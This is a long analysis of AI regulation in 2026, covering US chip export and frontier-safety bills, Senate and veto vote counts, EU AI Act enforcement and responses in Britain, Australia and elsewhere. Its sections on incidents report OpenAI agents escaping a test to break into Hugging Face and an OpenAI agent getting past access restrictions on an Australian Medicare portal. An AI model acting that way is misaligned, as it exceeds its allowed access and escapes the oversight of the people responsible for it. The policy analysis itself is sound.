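The scandal probably weakened the opposition to the chip bills. Nvidia had White House support when it lobbied against Banks's bill in 2025. In November 2026 it was looking for Democratic lobbyists, and Trump had just intervened personally to save its chief executive's job. If the White House had then asked Congress to drop the chip bills, many members would have seen it as another favor to Huang. At the December 3 hearing, Huang said that the most advanced chips should go to American companies. Banks reminded him that he had called the GAIN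 AI Act "detrimental" a year earlier.

The election may also have contributed, since Republican leaders had just lost both chambers and had less reason to defend an unpopular industry. The timing still fits Kingdon's account of policy windows well, because advocates had proposals ready when the scandal drew attention to the problem. But the scandal showed weak enforcement and possible espionage rather than that AI models are dangerous, so it is closer to the TikTok case than to the Hugging Face attack.

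Disputes over whether federal law should displace state laws have blocked many AI bills. Chip controls also avoid this problem, because states do not run export policy.

### The case against the controls

In *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, Tiahrt (2026), a former Republican congressman, argues that negotiators should leave the chip bills out of the defense bill, and that a bill without them would protect American technology without harming the chip industry. The harm to Nvidia from a Blackwell ban looks small because the company has told investors to expect no revenue from China, though it sold $2.4 billion of less advanced chips to the region in the three months to October. Toolmakers have more to lose. ASML expects about 20 percent of its 2026 revenue to come from China, and the Dutch government may resent an American law that restricts a Dutch company's sales.

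Nvidia has long argued that bans push Chinese buyers toward Chinese chips and help create a competitor. This is a serious objection to banning chip sales alone. The MATCH Act's controls on chipmaking machines partly address it, because Chinese chipmakers need foreign machines to make their most advanced chips. But the controls could also lead China to spend more on developing its own machines, and nobody can be sure how long China would need to develop them.

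Nvidia and other companies also said tracking chips was untested and might be technically impossible. Three days before the hearing, Nvidia announced it would require some foreign cloud companies to run software that can locate its processors. The announcement weakens the objection, though software that an honest customer agrees to install is much easier to build than a tracker that a smuggler cannot remove.

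Enforcement may be the bigger problem. The Commerce Department would carry out much of the new law, and lawmakers of both parties were criticizing how it had handled Megaspeed and the H200 licenses. The department closed part of the remote access loophole with a rule in November and put Megaspeed and six other companies on its list of restricted buyers, but it already had the power to do both before the scandal.

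### Five proposals for frontier models

No safety bill was as close to passing. Lori Trahan published a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act on November 19 and promised the full text later, according to the Targeted News Service. The same day, three House members released an outline of a bill called the SAFE AI Act. Anthropic's draft was circulating privately. The AI Kill Switch Act and the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act were already before Congress, but neither had passed a chamber. The table's entry for the revised FRONTIER Act gives the enforcement provisions of the July bill.

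| Proposal | Main duties | Enforcer | Power to stop a model | State laws | Sponsors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Safety frameworks, audits, incident reports; disclosure and audits of AI systems that help build new ones | Commerce Department, Attorney General and states | Secretary of Commerce, by emergency order | Displaces weaker ones | Trahan (D); Obernolte (R) has not agreed to the changes |
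| SAFE AI Act | Safety frameworks, incident reports, outside checks | Not named in the announcement | Emergency authority over serious and immediate dangers | Leaves stronger ones in force | Jacobs (D), Maloy (R), Beyer (D) |
| Anthropic's draft | Tests, safety plans, incident reports, outside evaluators, whistleblower protection | Commerce Department | Federal judge, at the department's request | Displaces some on disclosure, evaluation and incident reports | None; a company draft |
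| AI Kill Switch Act | Ability to shut systems down; incident reports within 15 days | Department of Homeland Security | The department, by order | No provision reported | Lieu (D), Moran (R) |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | No release of superintelligence; a pause in advanced development | Federal agency yet to be created | The ban itself | No provision reported | Sanders (I), Casar (D) |

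Trahan's main change concerns state laws. In June she accepted limits on them to get Jay Obernolte's support. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, report that she may now go ahead without him. Once Democrats control the House, she will not need his vote to pass a bill there. But she would lose the help of the Republican who has worked on the subject longest, and a Senate bill will still need Republican votes. The FRONTIER Act had 11 cosponsors from both parties by mid-November, according to Crowell & Moring, and the Republicans among them may not like the new version.

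The SAFE AI Act suggests that floor preemption does not have to be a Democratic position. Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, praised the bill for leaving room for "Utah and other states to set safeguards of their own," according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Utah already has AI laws that its politicians want to keep. The sponsors were still asking experts for advice on the text, so the hardest drafting questions remained open. (Senator Mark Warner has used the same name for a different plan, in which a federal standards agency would lead the testing of models.)

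Floor preemption would also help companies less than a single national rulebook, because developers would have to follow both the federal rules and any stricter state ones. Anthropic's draft would displace some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reports, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

### What the proposals would miss

Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI took responsibility for the Hugging Face attack, but the bill might not have covered that attack. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic Leadership* (2026), an incident counts only if it happens outside structured testing, and the bill covers systems that a company offers to others. OpenAI's agents broke out of a test, and their main model was unreleased.

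The bill also covers a system only if training took more than $100 million of computing and the operator earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous year. Read literally, the revenue condition would exempt a new model for its first year on the market, when people know least about its dangers. Congress could fix both gaps with a few changes to the definitions. As written, the bill is an example of the fifth premise failing, because lawmakers would be responding to an incident with a law that does not cover it.

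Another bill, the American AI Security Act, would have the government examine models before release. Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced it on November 10. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the National Security Agency would have 30 days, plus another 30 if needed, to check whether a model could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological and radiological weapons. The developer would generally have to follow the agency's recommendations before release, but could release the model if the agency missed its deadline.

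This approach resembles the 1938 drug law, which let a company start selling a drug after 60 days unless the government objected. It protects developers from indefinite delay, but an agency without enough staff would let models through by default. Gottheimer argues that private testers cannot replace the agency because they lack capacity and security clearances.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act goes furthest. According to Crowell & Moring, the abilities it uses to define superintelligence include speeding up AI research, getting into secured systems without permission, and continuing to run when a person tries to shut it down. OpenAI's agents have already gotten into secured systems without permission. The ban could cover systems that companies use today if a model needs only one of the listed abilities to qualify, but if it needs all of them, a developer could avoid the ban by removing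 one.

Supporters of a ban think audits and reports are far too weak for the danger. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told the Associated Press that building superintelligence is like playing Russian roulette. Dario Amodei of Anthropic argues that a halt is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states must not build such AI first and its benefits are large.

On November 30 Amodei published an outline for legislation that would do more than his company's draft. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* lists the outline's proposals, including risk assessments before a company trains a model or uses it internally, and outside evaluators with the same access as employees. Companies might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor. Trahan's revision would require developers to disclose such work and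 have it audited, but reports of it mention no waiting period. Representative Greg Casar, a sponsor of the ban, responded that AI too powerful for people to control should be illegal.

Other Democrats want to regulate the companies themselves. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) describes her framework, which would require any AI company worth $1 billion or more to get a charter from Congress and renew it every ten years. The framework does not define "AI company." The charter would give Congress a great deal of power over the industry, but Congress has not passed a frontier safety law and would struggle to review every large AI company on a schedule.

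### How many Republicans a bill needs

If every member of the new Congress votes and every Democrat votes yes, a bill needs the following:

| Step | Votes needed | Democrats | Republicans needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| House, passage | 218 | 259 | 0 |
| Senate, ending debate | 60 | 56 | 4 |
| House, overriding a veto | 290 | 259 | 31 |
| Senate, overriding a veto | 67 | 56 | 11 |

The reported results leave three House seats unassigned. If Democrats won all of them, they would need 28 House Republicans for an override instead of 31. Absences would also lower the number of votes needed, because an override takes two-thirds of those voting. If four Republican senators stayed away, the votes of eight other Republicans would be enough. Ending debate in the Senate would still take 60 votes, however many senators turned up.

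Winning four Republican votes seems achievable. Josh Hawley wrote the compulsory testing bill, and John Kennedy wrote a kill-switch bill. Ted Cruz and John Thune took part in the September talks. 80,000 Hours' *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, a podcast episode that strongly favors regulation, also concludes that 60 votes are probably within reach.

But these four senators want different things. Hawley opposed federal limits on state AI laws in 2025, while Cruz has spent two years trying to get them. A bill with floor preemption might win Hawley's vote but lose Cruz's. Strengthening the preemption to bring Cruz back could lose Hawley, along with Democrats who want to protect their states' laws. For every Democrat who votes no, the sponsors must find another Republican. Democrats have shown they will reject a bill they consider too weak, as they did with the data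 center bill before the election.

The veto is a much bigger problem. To override it, 11 Republican senators (a quarter of the party's members in the Senate) and 31 Republican representatives (about 18 percent of its members in the House) would have to vote against their own president on a subject where he has taken a loud public position. 80,000 Hours expects that to be very hard at the current level of concern, and thinks sponsors who tried it might have to weaken the bill until it was not worth much.

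Large majorities in Congress have prevailed over Trump before. In 2017 Congress passed sanctions on Russia by 98 to 2 in the Senate and 419 to 3 in the House, and he signed them while calling the law "seriously flawed." In December 2020 he vetoed the annual defense bill, partly because it did not repeal Section 230, and Congress overrode him nine days later. Most Republicans had supported both bills from the start. Similar support is plausible for modest AI measures, such as incident reports or better protection of model weights from theft, but much less likely for a power to block model releases.

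Democrats could also offer Trump something he wants. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told the Associated Press that they might do well to align their bills with the White House's March framework. The parts he named were about children, electricity prices, copyright, censorship and education. A law limited to these subjects could win Trump's signature and still leave frontier models unregulated. To regulate those models, Democrats would have to attach safety rules to those provisions, and Trump could ask for strong preemption in return.

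While Trump is president, Democrats can probably pass a safety bill through the House and might get it through the Senate, but he will have a large influence on what becomes law. The best way to get safety rules past him is to attach them to a defense bill, because vetoing it would also block the military policy in it. Democrats will control the drafting of the next defense bill, but like a separate safety bill, it will need 60 votes in the Senate.

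### A new committee, or the old ones

Democrats also disagreed about which committee should write the law. Senator John Hickenlooper of Colorado, who thought Congress had done too little since the forums of 2023, proposed a select committee on AI. He withheld his support in the party's leadership contest while he pressed both candidates for a plan. Chris Van Hollen, one of the candidates, wanted a joint committee of both chambers, according to an Associated Press report carried by WFTV. Chuck Schumer, who won on December 1, had not stated a position.

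A single committee could keep a broad bill from being sent to many committees, a problem Obernolte and Trahan faced in June, when their draft would have gone to as many as eight. But the chairs of existing committees would lose influence. Semafor reported that some incoming House chairs were lobbying against the idea. Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader who is set to become Speaker, had declined in October to rule it out. In the Senate, Ron Wyden asked for specifics before taking a position, and Cruz said that moving the subject out of his committee and others "makes no sense."

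The effect of an AI committee would depend on its powers. In 2007 Democrats created a House select committee on global warming, but the chairs of existing committees made sure it could not write bills. It held hearings for four years, while the climate bill the House passed in 2009 came from the Energy and Commerce Committee. An AI committee with the same limits would probably educate members and delay legislation, much as Schumer's forums did. One that could send bills to the floor could speed up legislation, if the party's leaders were willing to take that power from their own colleagues.

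The new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus avoids this fight because a caucus has no formal power over bills. George Whitesides and Don Beyer, both Democrats, lead it with Moran. Beyer also sponsors the SAFE AI Act, so two of the competing proposals have a sponsor among the caucus's leaders. When an AI system malfunctions or is compromised, the caucus plans to ask its contacts in industry, government and the intelligence agencies what happened and then advise Congress. It cannot issue subpoenas, so it will learn only what those contacts choose to share. After the Hugging Face attack, most of what members knew came from OpenAI and investigators it had picked, so even a modest independent source would help.

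Lieu wants Congress to pass his kill-switch bill before January 3. House Democrats elected him caucus chair in November, making him the fourth-ranking Democrat in the House. But Republicans decide which bills get a vote until January 3, and his was still in the Homeland Security Committee in late November.

Cruz told the Associated Press that he hoped the parties would find "common ground on addressing catastrophic risk" in the next Congress, and that bipartisan talks had already begun. He will lose his chairmanship in January, and with it the power to keep a safety bill from a committee vote. But because he recently tried to freeze state AI laws, he could still bring along Republicans who would never follow Hawley. In September he described the danger as biological and nuclear threats, so Democrats will want to know whether he would now also accept rules on AI agents that hack other companies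 or escape their developers' control.

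## 2021 to 2026: the European Union legislates before an incident

The European Union passed the AI Act, a binding law that covers frontier models, in 2024, two years before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. No disaster prompted the law. It began in 2021 as a proposal about everyday uses of AI, and lawmakers added rules for frontier models while they were considering the bill.

### From product safety to general-purpose models

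With few exceptions, only the European Commission, the EU's executive, can propose EU laws. The elected Parliament and the Council, which represents the 27 national governments, then amend the proposal and must agree on one text.

The Commission published its AI proposal in April 2021 and modeled it on the EU's rules for products such as toys and elevators. Under those rules, before selling a product, a manufacturer checks it against set requirements, documents the result and puts a safety mark on it. The proposal banned a few uses of AI, such as social scoring by governments. It classed others as "high-risk," including software that screens job applicants or rates people's credit, and set requirements for their data, documentation and human oversight.

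This scheme depended on knowing a system's purpose, which nobody can specify for a general-purpose model. Governments had noticed the problem before ChatGPT appeared. Their joint position of December 2022, adopted six days after its release, left the Commission to write the rules for such systems later. After ChatGPT, what had been a drafting problem became the main dispute. In June 2023 Parliament voted 499 to 28 for a version that would require developers of these models to test for foreseeable risks and reduce them. This partly supports the claim that lawmakers respond to demonstrations, though ChatGPT had mostly shown that the technology was useful and popular.

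In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for AI models themselves. They wanted to regulate uses of AI and let model developers follow codes of conduct, with no penalties at first. They argued that untested rules would hold back young European companies. France had Mistral, a Paris developer that a former French digital minister was advising, and Germany had Aleph Alpha.

France, Germany and Italy came close to having a veto. A law needs the support of 15 governments representing 65 percent of the EU's population, and four governments representing more than 35 percent can block it. The three countries have about 47 percent between them, so they needed only one ally.

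Negotiators reached a deal in December 2023, after three days of talks. The deal kept binding duties but reserved the heaviest for models above a threshold that few had reached. The models Mistral had released were well below it. The parliamentary elections due in June 2024 also gave both sides a reason to finish. All 27 governments endorsed the text in February 2024, Parliament passed it 523 to 46 in March, and it entered into force on August 1.

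### What developers must do

The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk." The law presumes that a model has such risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. It can also argue that its model poses no systemic risk. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold, and can raise or lower the threshold without a new law.

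The developer of a model with systemic risk has four further duties:

- **Evaluation.** It must test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave.
- **Risk mitigation.** It must assess and reduce systemic risks, including those that come from developing the model.
- **Incident reports.** It must record serious incidents and report them without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.
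- **Security.** It must protect the model and the computers it runs on.

The dangers listed in the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* include weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. The list is broader than the FRONTIER Act's, and the EU law sets no minimum death toll or dollar loss. Releasing a model openly does not exempt its developer from these duties, as Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) explains.

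The law describes these duties in a few lines, and most of the detail is in a code of practice that independent experts published in July 2025. Companies that sign its safety chapter promise to write a framework stating which risks they would accept, to send the AI Office a report on each model before releasing it, and, with some exceptions, to use outside evaluators. A first incident report is due within two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, and ten for a death. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, notes that the code also covers insider threats and requires measures such as multi-factor authentication.

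OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed the code. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign, saying the code created legal uncertainty. A company that refuses must still obey the law and show in some other way that it does.

California, New York and Illinois later imposed similar duties to publish frameworks and report incidents. The European law goes further by requiring developers to reduce the risks as well as describe them. But like the state laws, it does not make them get permission before releasing a model.

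### What the Commission has done with its powers

The duties on models took effect on August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year and depended on companies' voluntary cooperation until then. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI* reported in May 2026 that OpenAI had offered the Commission access to a new model, but that the Commission had met with Anthropic four or five times without getting access to Mythos. Britain's AI Security Institute had already tested Mythos, although Britain had no comparable law.

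Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate models itself and order a developer to reduce a risk. In extreme cases, it can restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the market. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), fines can reach 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €20 billion in revenue, the maximum would be €600 million, far more than the American state laws allow for a single violation.

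The powers arrived 12 days after OpenAI took responsibility for the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI and Anthropic had already briefed the Commission on their incidents by July 31, as Foo (2026) reported for Reuters. The Commission then proceeded in steps:

1. In late August it sent its first formal requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said about ten companies with the most advanced models got questions about safety and about twenty others got questions about copyright and training data, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. Some of the companies were Chinese.
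2. In October the AI Office sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about their incidents, after finding the documents they had volunteered insufficient. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, attributes this to a Euronews report.
3. On November 6 it asked both companies how many incidents had happened and which had occurred in Europe.
4. It received their replies on November 24, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*.

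On December 4, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies in December or January. The Commission confirmed only that it had sent requests and was studying the answers. It had not yet fined anyone under its new powers over models.

According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Virkkunen acknowledged in November that the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press, although the companies had reported incidents as the law requires. She also acknowledged that the companies did not always know what their agents were doing. Developers cannot report what they do not know, which makes the Commission's own testing more important. The Commission is building secure facilities for examining the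 most advanced models, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

### Does the law cover an escape during testing?

The AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a model goes on the market. Lawyers told reporters that this exemption leaves the Commission without authority over the summer's incidents, which happened during tests.

The Commission could reasonably answer that the duty to reduce systemic risk expressly includes risks from development, which would mean little if nothing before release counted. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the Commission could treat the incidents as failures of risk assessment during internal research. The Hugging Face attack also involved GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model. If OpenAI had already released it in Europe, the exemption would be hard to apply to that model. The exemption also does not cover testing "in real world conditions,"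 but the law uses that phrase for planned trials outside a laboratory, and nobody planned the attack.

The Commission's case is therefore stronger for released models than for OpenAI's unreleased prototype. The EU's courts may have to decide, since a company facing a large fine has a strong incentive to appeal.

### The pressure to retreat

Both European and American companies objected to the law. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked the Commission to postpone the main duties by two years, saying the rules were unclear and overlapped with other laws. A Commission spokesman replied that there would be no pause, but four months later the Commission proposed pausing part of the law.

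The American government objected to EU technology law in general. Vice President JD Vance warned in Paris in February 2025 that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry. The American government says the EU targets American companies unfairly, while the Commission says its laws apply wherever a company is based, and it fined the Chinese marketplace AliExpress €550 million in July 2026 (The Irish Times' *ChatGPT faces tougher rules under EU online safety regime* (2026)). After the Commission fined Google that month under a competition law, President Trump threatened "substantial" tariffs, according to the Russian-language report *ЕС получил право проверять модели OpenAI, Anthropic и Google* (2026).

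The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Omnibus, amended the AI Act. The changes took effect on July 27, 2026, six days before many of the high-risk rules were due to apply.

| Rule | Original date | Date after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on uses such as social scoring | February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties on general-purpose models, including those with systemic risk | August 2025; August 2027 for models already on the market | Unchanged |
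| Commission's power to enforce those duties | August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Chatbots must identify themselves; deepfakes need labels | August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content | August 2026 | December 2026 for systems already on the market; unchanged for new ones |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring and credit | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2027 | August 2028 |
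| Ban on AI systems for making sexual images of people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | None | December 2026 |

The Omnibus therefore postponed none of the duties aimed at catastrophic risk, though it permanently loosened some other rules. Companies no longer have to ensure that their staff understand AI, only to take measures to help them understand it, and most rules for AI in machinery will move to a separate law. But the Omnibus also gave the AI Office more power over products, such as chatbots, that a company builds on its own model. The office can now inspect the company's premises in the EU and impose daily penalties until the company complies.

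The official reason for the delay was that the technical standards that companies needed were late, as were the national authorities meant to enforce the rules. This was true, and fining a company for missing a standard that did not exist would have been unfair. Political pressure probably mattered too, but Washington is unlikely to have dictated the outcome. The duties on frontier models fall mainly on American companies, so a Commission trying to please Trump would have delayed those first. The Commission could still give way more quietly, by never opening a case or by settling for a small fine.

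### Why Europe moved first

The Commission's role in proposing laws explains the early start. Ursula von der Leyen promised AI legislation before she became its president in 2019, and her officials could spend years preparing a text without waiting for a crisis. A Commission proposal goes straight to Parliament and the member states' governments, and it faces no filibuster or presidential veto. The Commission can also stop a proposed law by withdrawing it, as it did in 2025 with its proposal on liability for harm caused by AI.

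The single market gave companies a reason to accept regulation, because one European law spared them from facing 27 national ones. Both the AI Act and the Omnibus are based on the EU's power to harmonize national rules so that businesses can trade across borders. Congress could offer companies the same bargain, but American states already had AI laws to defend by the time it tried. European governments had hardly any in 2021, so the dispute over preemption that has divided Democrats and Republicans barely arose there.

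Europe also had little to lose. The Decoder describes it as having no frontier AI companies, so most of the costs fell on foreign companies. The November 2023 fight is good evidence that this mattered, because France and Germany resisted once they had promising developers to protect, and the compromise largely spared those developers. But many countries without a frontier developer have passed no such law, so this cannot fully explain Europe's law. Europe may also come to have more to lose. Virkkunen wants to speed up work on European models, and a government funding a national champion may be less eager to see the AI Office investigate it.

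The Commission's role probably mattered most of the three, because the Commission gave lawmakers a bill before anyone knew they would need one. When ChatGPT appeared, European lawmakers only had to amend that bill, while American supporters of regulation had to start without one.

### Did Europe legislate too early?

Critics say the EU wrote rules for a technology it did not yet understand. The 2021 proposal needed a major rewrite within two years, and its high-risk rules were still not ready to apply after five. The threshold of 10^25 operations dates from the time of GPT-4, and the testing exemption assumes that a model can do little harm before release. In 2026, members of the European Parliament called the rules inadequate for models such as Mythos, according to Agence Europe. A Commission official answered that the framework was "designed to be future-proof" and now needed proper implementation.

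The rules on frontier models have worked better than the rest of the law. The high-risk rules, which depended on detailed standards for many kinds of product, were delayed. The frontier rules set out a few broad duties and left the details to a code that experts can revise. These rules allowed the Commission to question OpenAI and Anthropic under threat of fines within weeks of the attacks, while Congress could only send letters and hold hearings. Had the EU waited until 2026 to legislate, it might have defined testing better, but it would have had no powers over these companies that summer.

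The testing exemption is harder to fix, because only a new law can change it. If the courts side with the companies, the Commission will have to propose an amendment. The Omnibus took less than eight months from proposal to signature, so the EU could close the gap fairly quickly if most governments still wanted to.

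## 2022 to 2026: Britain, Canada, Australia, South Korea, Japan and Brazil

Of these six democracies, only South Korea had a binding law aimed at frontier models by early December 2026. When the law took effect in January 2026, its government believed that no existing model met the law's criteria. Australia and Japan were planning bills for 2027, and Britain had promised one in 2024 but never introduced it.

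| Country | Main measure | State in early December 2026 | Duties on frontier developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Frontier bill promised in July 2024 | Never introduced; a clause on AI incidents is in a cybersecurity bill | None specific to catastrophic risk |
| Canada | Artificial Intelligence and Data Act of 2022 | Lapsed in January 2025; narrower bills followed in June 2026 | Chatbot content and personal data only |
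| Australia | Mandatory safety standards and a regulator | Announced in November 2026; bill due in 2027 | Safety measures, outside checks and incident reports |
| South Korea | AI Basic Act | In force since January 2026, with no fines for at least a year | Risk management above a computing threshold |
| Japan | Amendment to the AI act of 2025 | Outline published in November 2026; bill due in 2027 | Safeguards and incident reports for widely used services |
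| Brazil | AI bill | Passed the Senate in December 2024; waiting in a Chamber committee | Assessment of their own systems, payment for copyrighted material |

### Britain: a large majority and no bill

Labour won 411 of the 650 seats in the House of Commons in July 2024, enough to pass almost any bill. In its first King's Speech, the list of laws a British government plans to introduce, it promised to "place requirements on those working to develop the most powerful artificial intelligence models." Computer Weekly's *The upcoming King's Speech* (2026) reports that a draft bill was due at the end of 2024 but did not appear. Ministers reportedly held it back in early 2025 to stay in step with the new Trump administration, and later wanted to combine it with rules on copyright. Mondaq's *King's Speech 2026* (2026) notes that the next King's Speech, in May 2026, contained no AI bill.

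Instead of passing a law, Britain relied on its AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models with the developers' consent. This worked well with Mythos, which the institute tested while the European Commission was still seeking access. But the Trump administration then blocked testing bodies outside the United States from examining new American models, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. The institute had resumed its tests by October 2026. A British law could not have overruled the American government, but it could have barred untested models from the British market, giving American companies a reason to ask Washington for an exception.

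In May 2026 Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would have let a minister shut down data centers or AI systems in an emergency. Operators could have challenged the decision in the High Court. Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* reported 11 supporters from Labour and the Conservatives, but the government did not endorse the amendment.

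In September Sobel introduced a separate bill to ban artificial superintelligence. According to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026), the bill defines this as a system that could seriously damage British security by neutralizing or getting around the authorities. Bills from individual members rarely become law, because the government controls most debating time.

Parliament's committees can only make recommendations. In September 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights called for an AI bill to deal with the "scale and seriousness" of the threat to human rights, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*. In November the Commons committee on business and science asked for an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session. Its report, summarized in the Society for Computers & Law's *Select Committee calls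 for an AI Safety and Security Bill*, found ten gaps in British safeguards, including the lack of any legal power to examine models or stop a dangerous release. The committee wants a regulator, separate from the AI Security Institute, that could pause high-risk training and testing. This power would apply to models that escape during development, which the EU's law may not cover.

The government had some reason to hesitate. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, points out that Britain has no developer of general-purpose frontier models and depends on American and Chinese ones. She cites research finding that, compared with the United States, developers had delayed or withheld 7 percent of model releases in Britain and 11 percent in the EU. But Britain had no frontier law, so its 7 percent must have other causes, and Europe's stricter rules may explain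 only the four-point difference. Ministers also seem not to have agreed among themselves. In October, Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, described a government struggling to decide how far rules should go and which risks they should address.

After the summer's incidents, the government took a smaller step by adding a clause on AI to the cybersecurity bill. A week earlier, on October 12, AI minister Kanishka Narayan had said the government would "legislate wherever necessary." Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organization, replied that he had offered "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers," ITPro reported in *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*.

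People disagreed about how strong the clause was. Smith thought it gave ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and make them test their models. She also objected that the government had added it at the last stage for amendments, leaving hardly any time for scrutiny. By the time the Commons debated the bill in late November, Miller, who works for a company that monitors AI agents, considered the clause far too weak. In *Cyber security*, he described it as letting the government gather information after someone's "loss of oversight or control" of an agent causes an incident. Reporting a near miss would remain voluntary. When a member asked for an example of what the clause would cover, the minister said he might have to write to her. On either reading, the clause helps the government investigate but does not set standing safety duties for developers.

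In late November, a cyberattack forced the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits, to take some services offline. Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a committee that the attack's speed and nature suggested the attackers had used AI. Payments continued, and he said there was no evidence that anyone had taken personal data. The AI Security Institute had also written to him on November 29 to warn that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it, according to Nation.Cymru's *Plaid Cymru MP urges Burnham to push for global AI safeguards*.

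Burnham responded by creating a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and promising to seek an international agreement when Britain leads the G20 in 2027. He asked developers to be transparent in 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, and offered them the institute's help with testing. The *Financial Times*, quoted in The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, called this a significant shift for a prime minister who had treated AI as largely peripheral. He may still decide on a bill, but his first response relied on other governments and on the companies, even though his party had the votes to pass a law.

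American supporters of a safety bill needed 13 Republican senators as well as every Democrat to end a filibuster in the 2025–2026 Congress, and will need four Republicans as well as every Democrat in the next one. In Britain, supporters had to persuade only the prime minister and his cabinet, but they could not do so for more than two years, under two prime ministers.

### Australia and the Medicare portal

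In 2024 Australia's Labor government promised mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI. It abandoned them on December 2, 2025, in a National AI Plan that relied on existing laws instead, as Mondaq's *Australia Now Has A National AI Plan. Now What?* explains. The plan also set up an AI Safety Institute with A$30 million and no legal powers. IDM's *AI Safety Takes Backseat in National Plan* quotes a law professor, Niloufer Selvadurai, who welcomed the change because AI has so many uses. Rebecca Johnson, an AI ethicist, compared relying on existing laws to regulating drones with road rules, and warned that AI agents "carry out tasks" rather than just generate text.

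Six months later, an OpenAI agent collecting data on Australian public health spending got past access restrictions on a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance program. It opened private files of general Medicare data, but OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the direct consequences minor.

The way OpenAI notified the government caused as much anger as the breach. OpenAI did not notice what its agent had done until August. It told the government on September 10 by emailing a low-level public inbox, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles had met Sam Altman about a week earlier. OpenAI took at least ten days to report the breach after discovering it, more than three times the 72 hours that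 New York's law will allow for most incidents. But a reporting deadline would not have helped during the weeks before OpenAI noticed the breach.

In October, OpenAI and Anthropic told Australia's parliament that they would welcome a law requiring them to report breaches by their agents, and acknowledged that reporting was currently voluntary. On November 10, Albanese accepted all 18 recommendations of a government review. According to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*, he promised a regulator that would oversee security during development and deployment, evaluate models independently and impose significant penalties.

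The review also suggested a new crime, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. A company would commit this crime if a model it had developed engaged in harmful conduct and the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent the harm. Prosecutors would therefore not have to prove intent, which hacking laws often require. The Medicare breach apparently broke no existing Australian law, and the police had not opened an investigation.

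The offence is still only an option for officials to consider, and its effect would depend on what courts accept as "reasonable steps." Staffing could also be a problem. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where the government would find people qualified to test the models.

### Did the breach change Australian policy?

The sequence of events suggests that the breach changed the government's position. The government had abandoned mandatory guardrails in December 2025, but about seven weeks after disclosing the breach, it announced binding standards with penalties. The duty to report breaches and the proposed criminal offence came from a review it ordered because of the incident.

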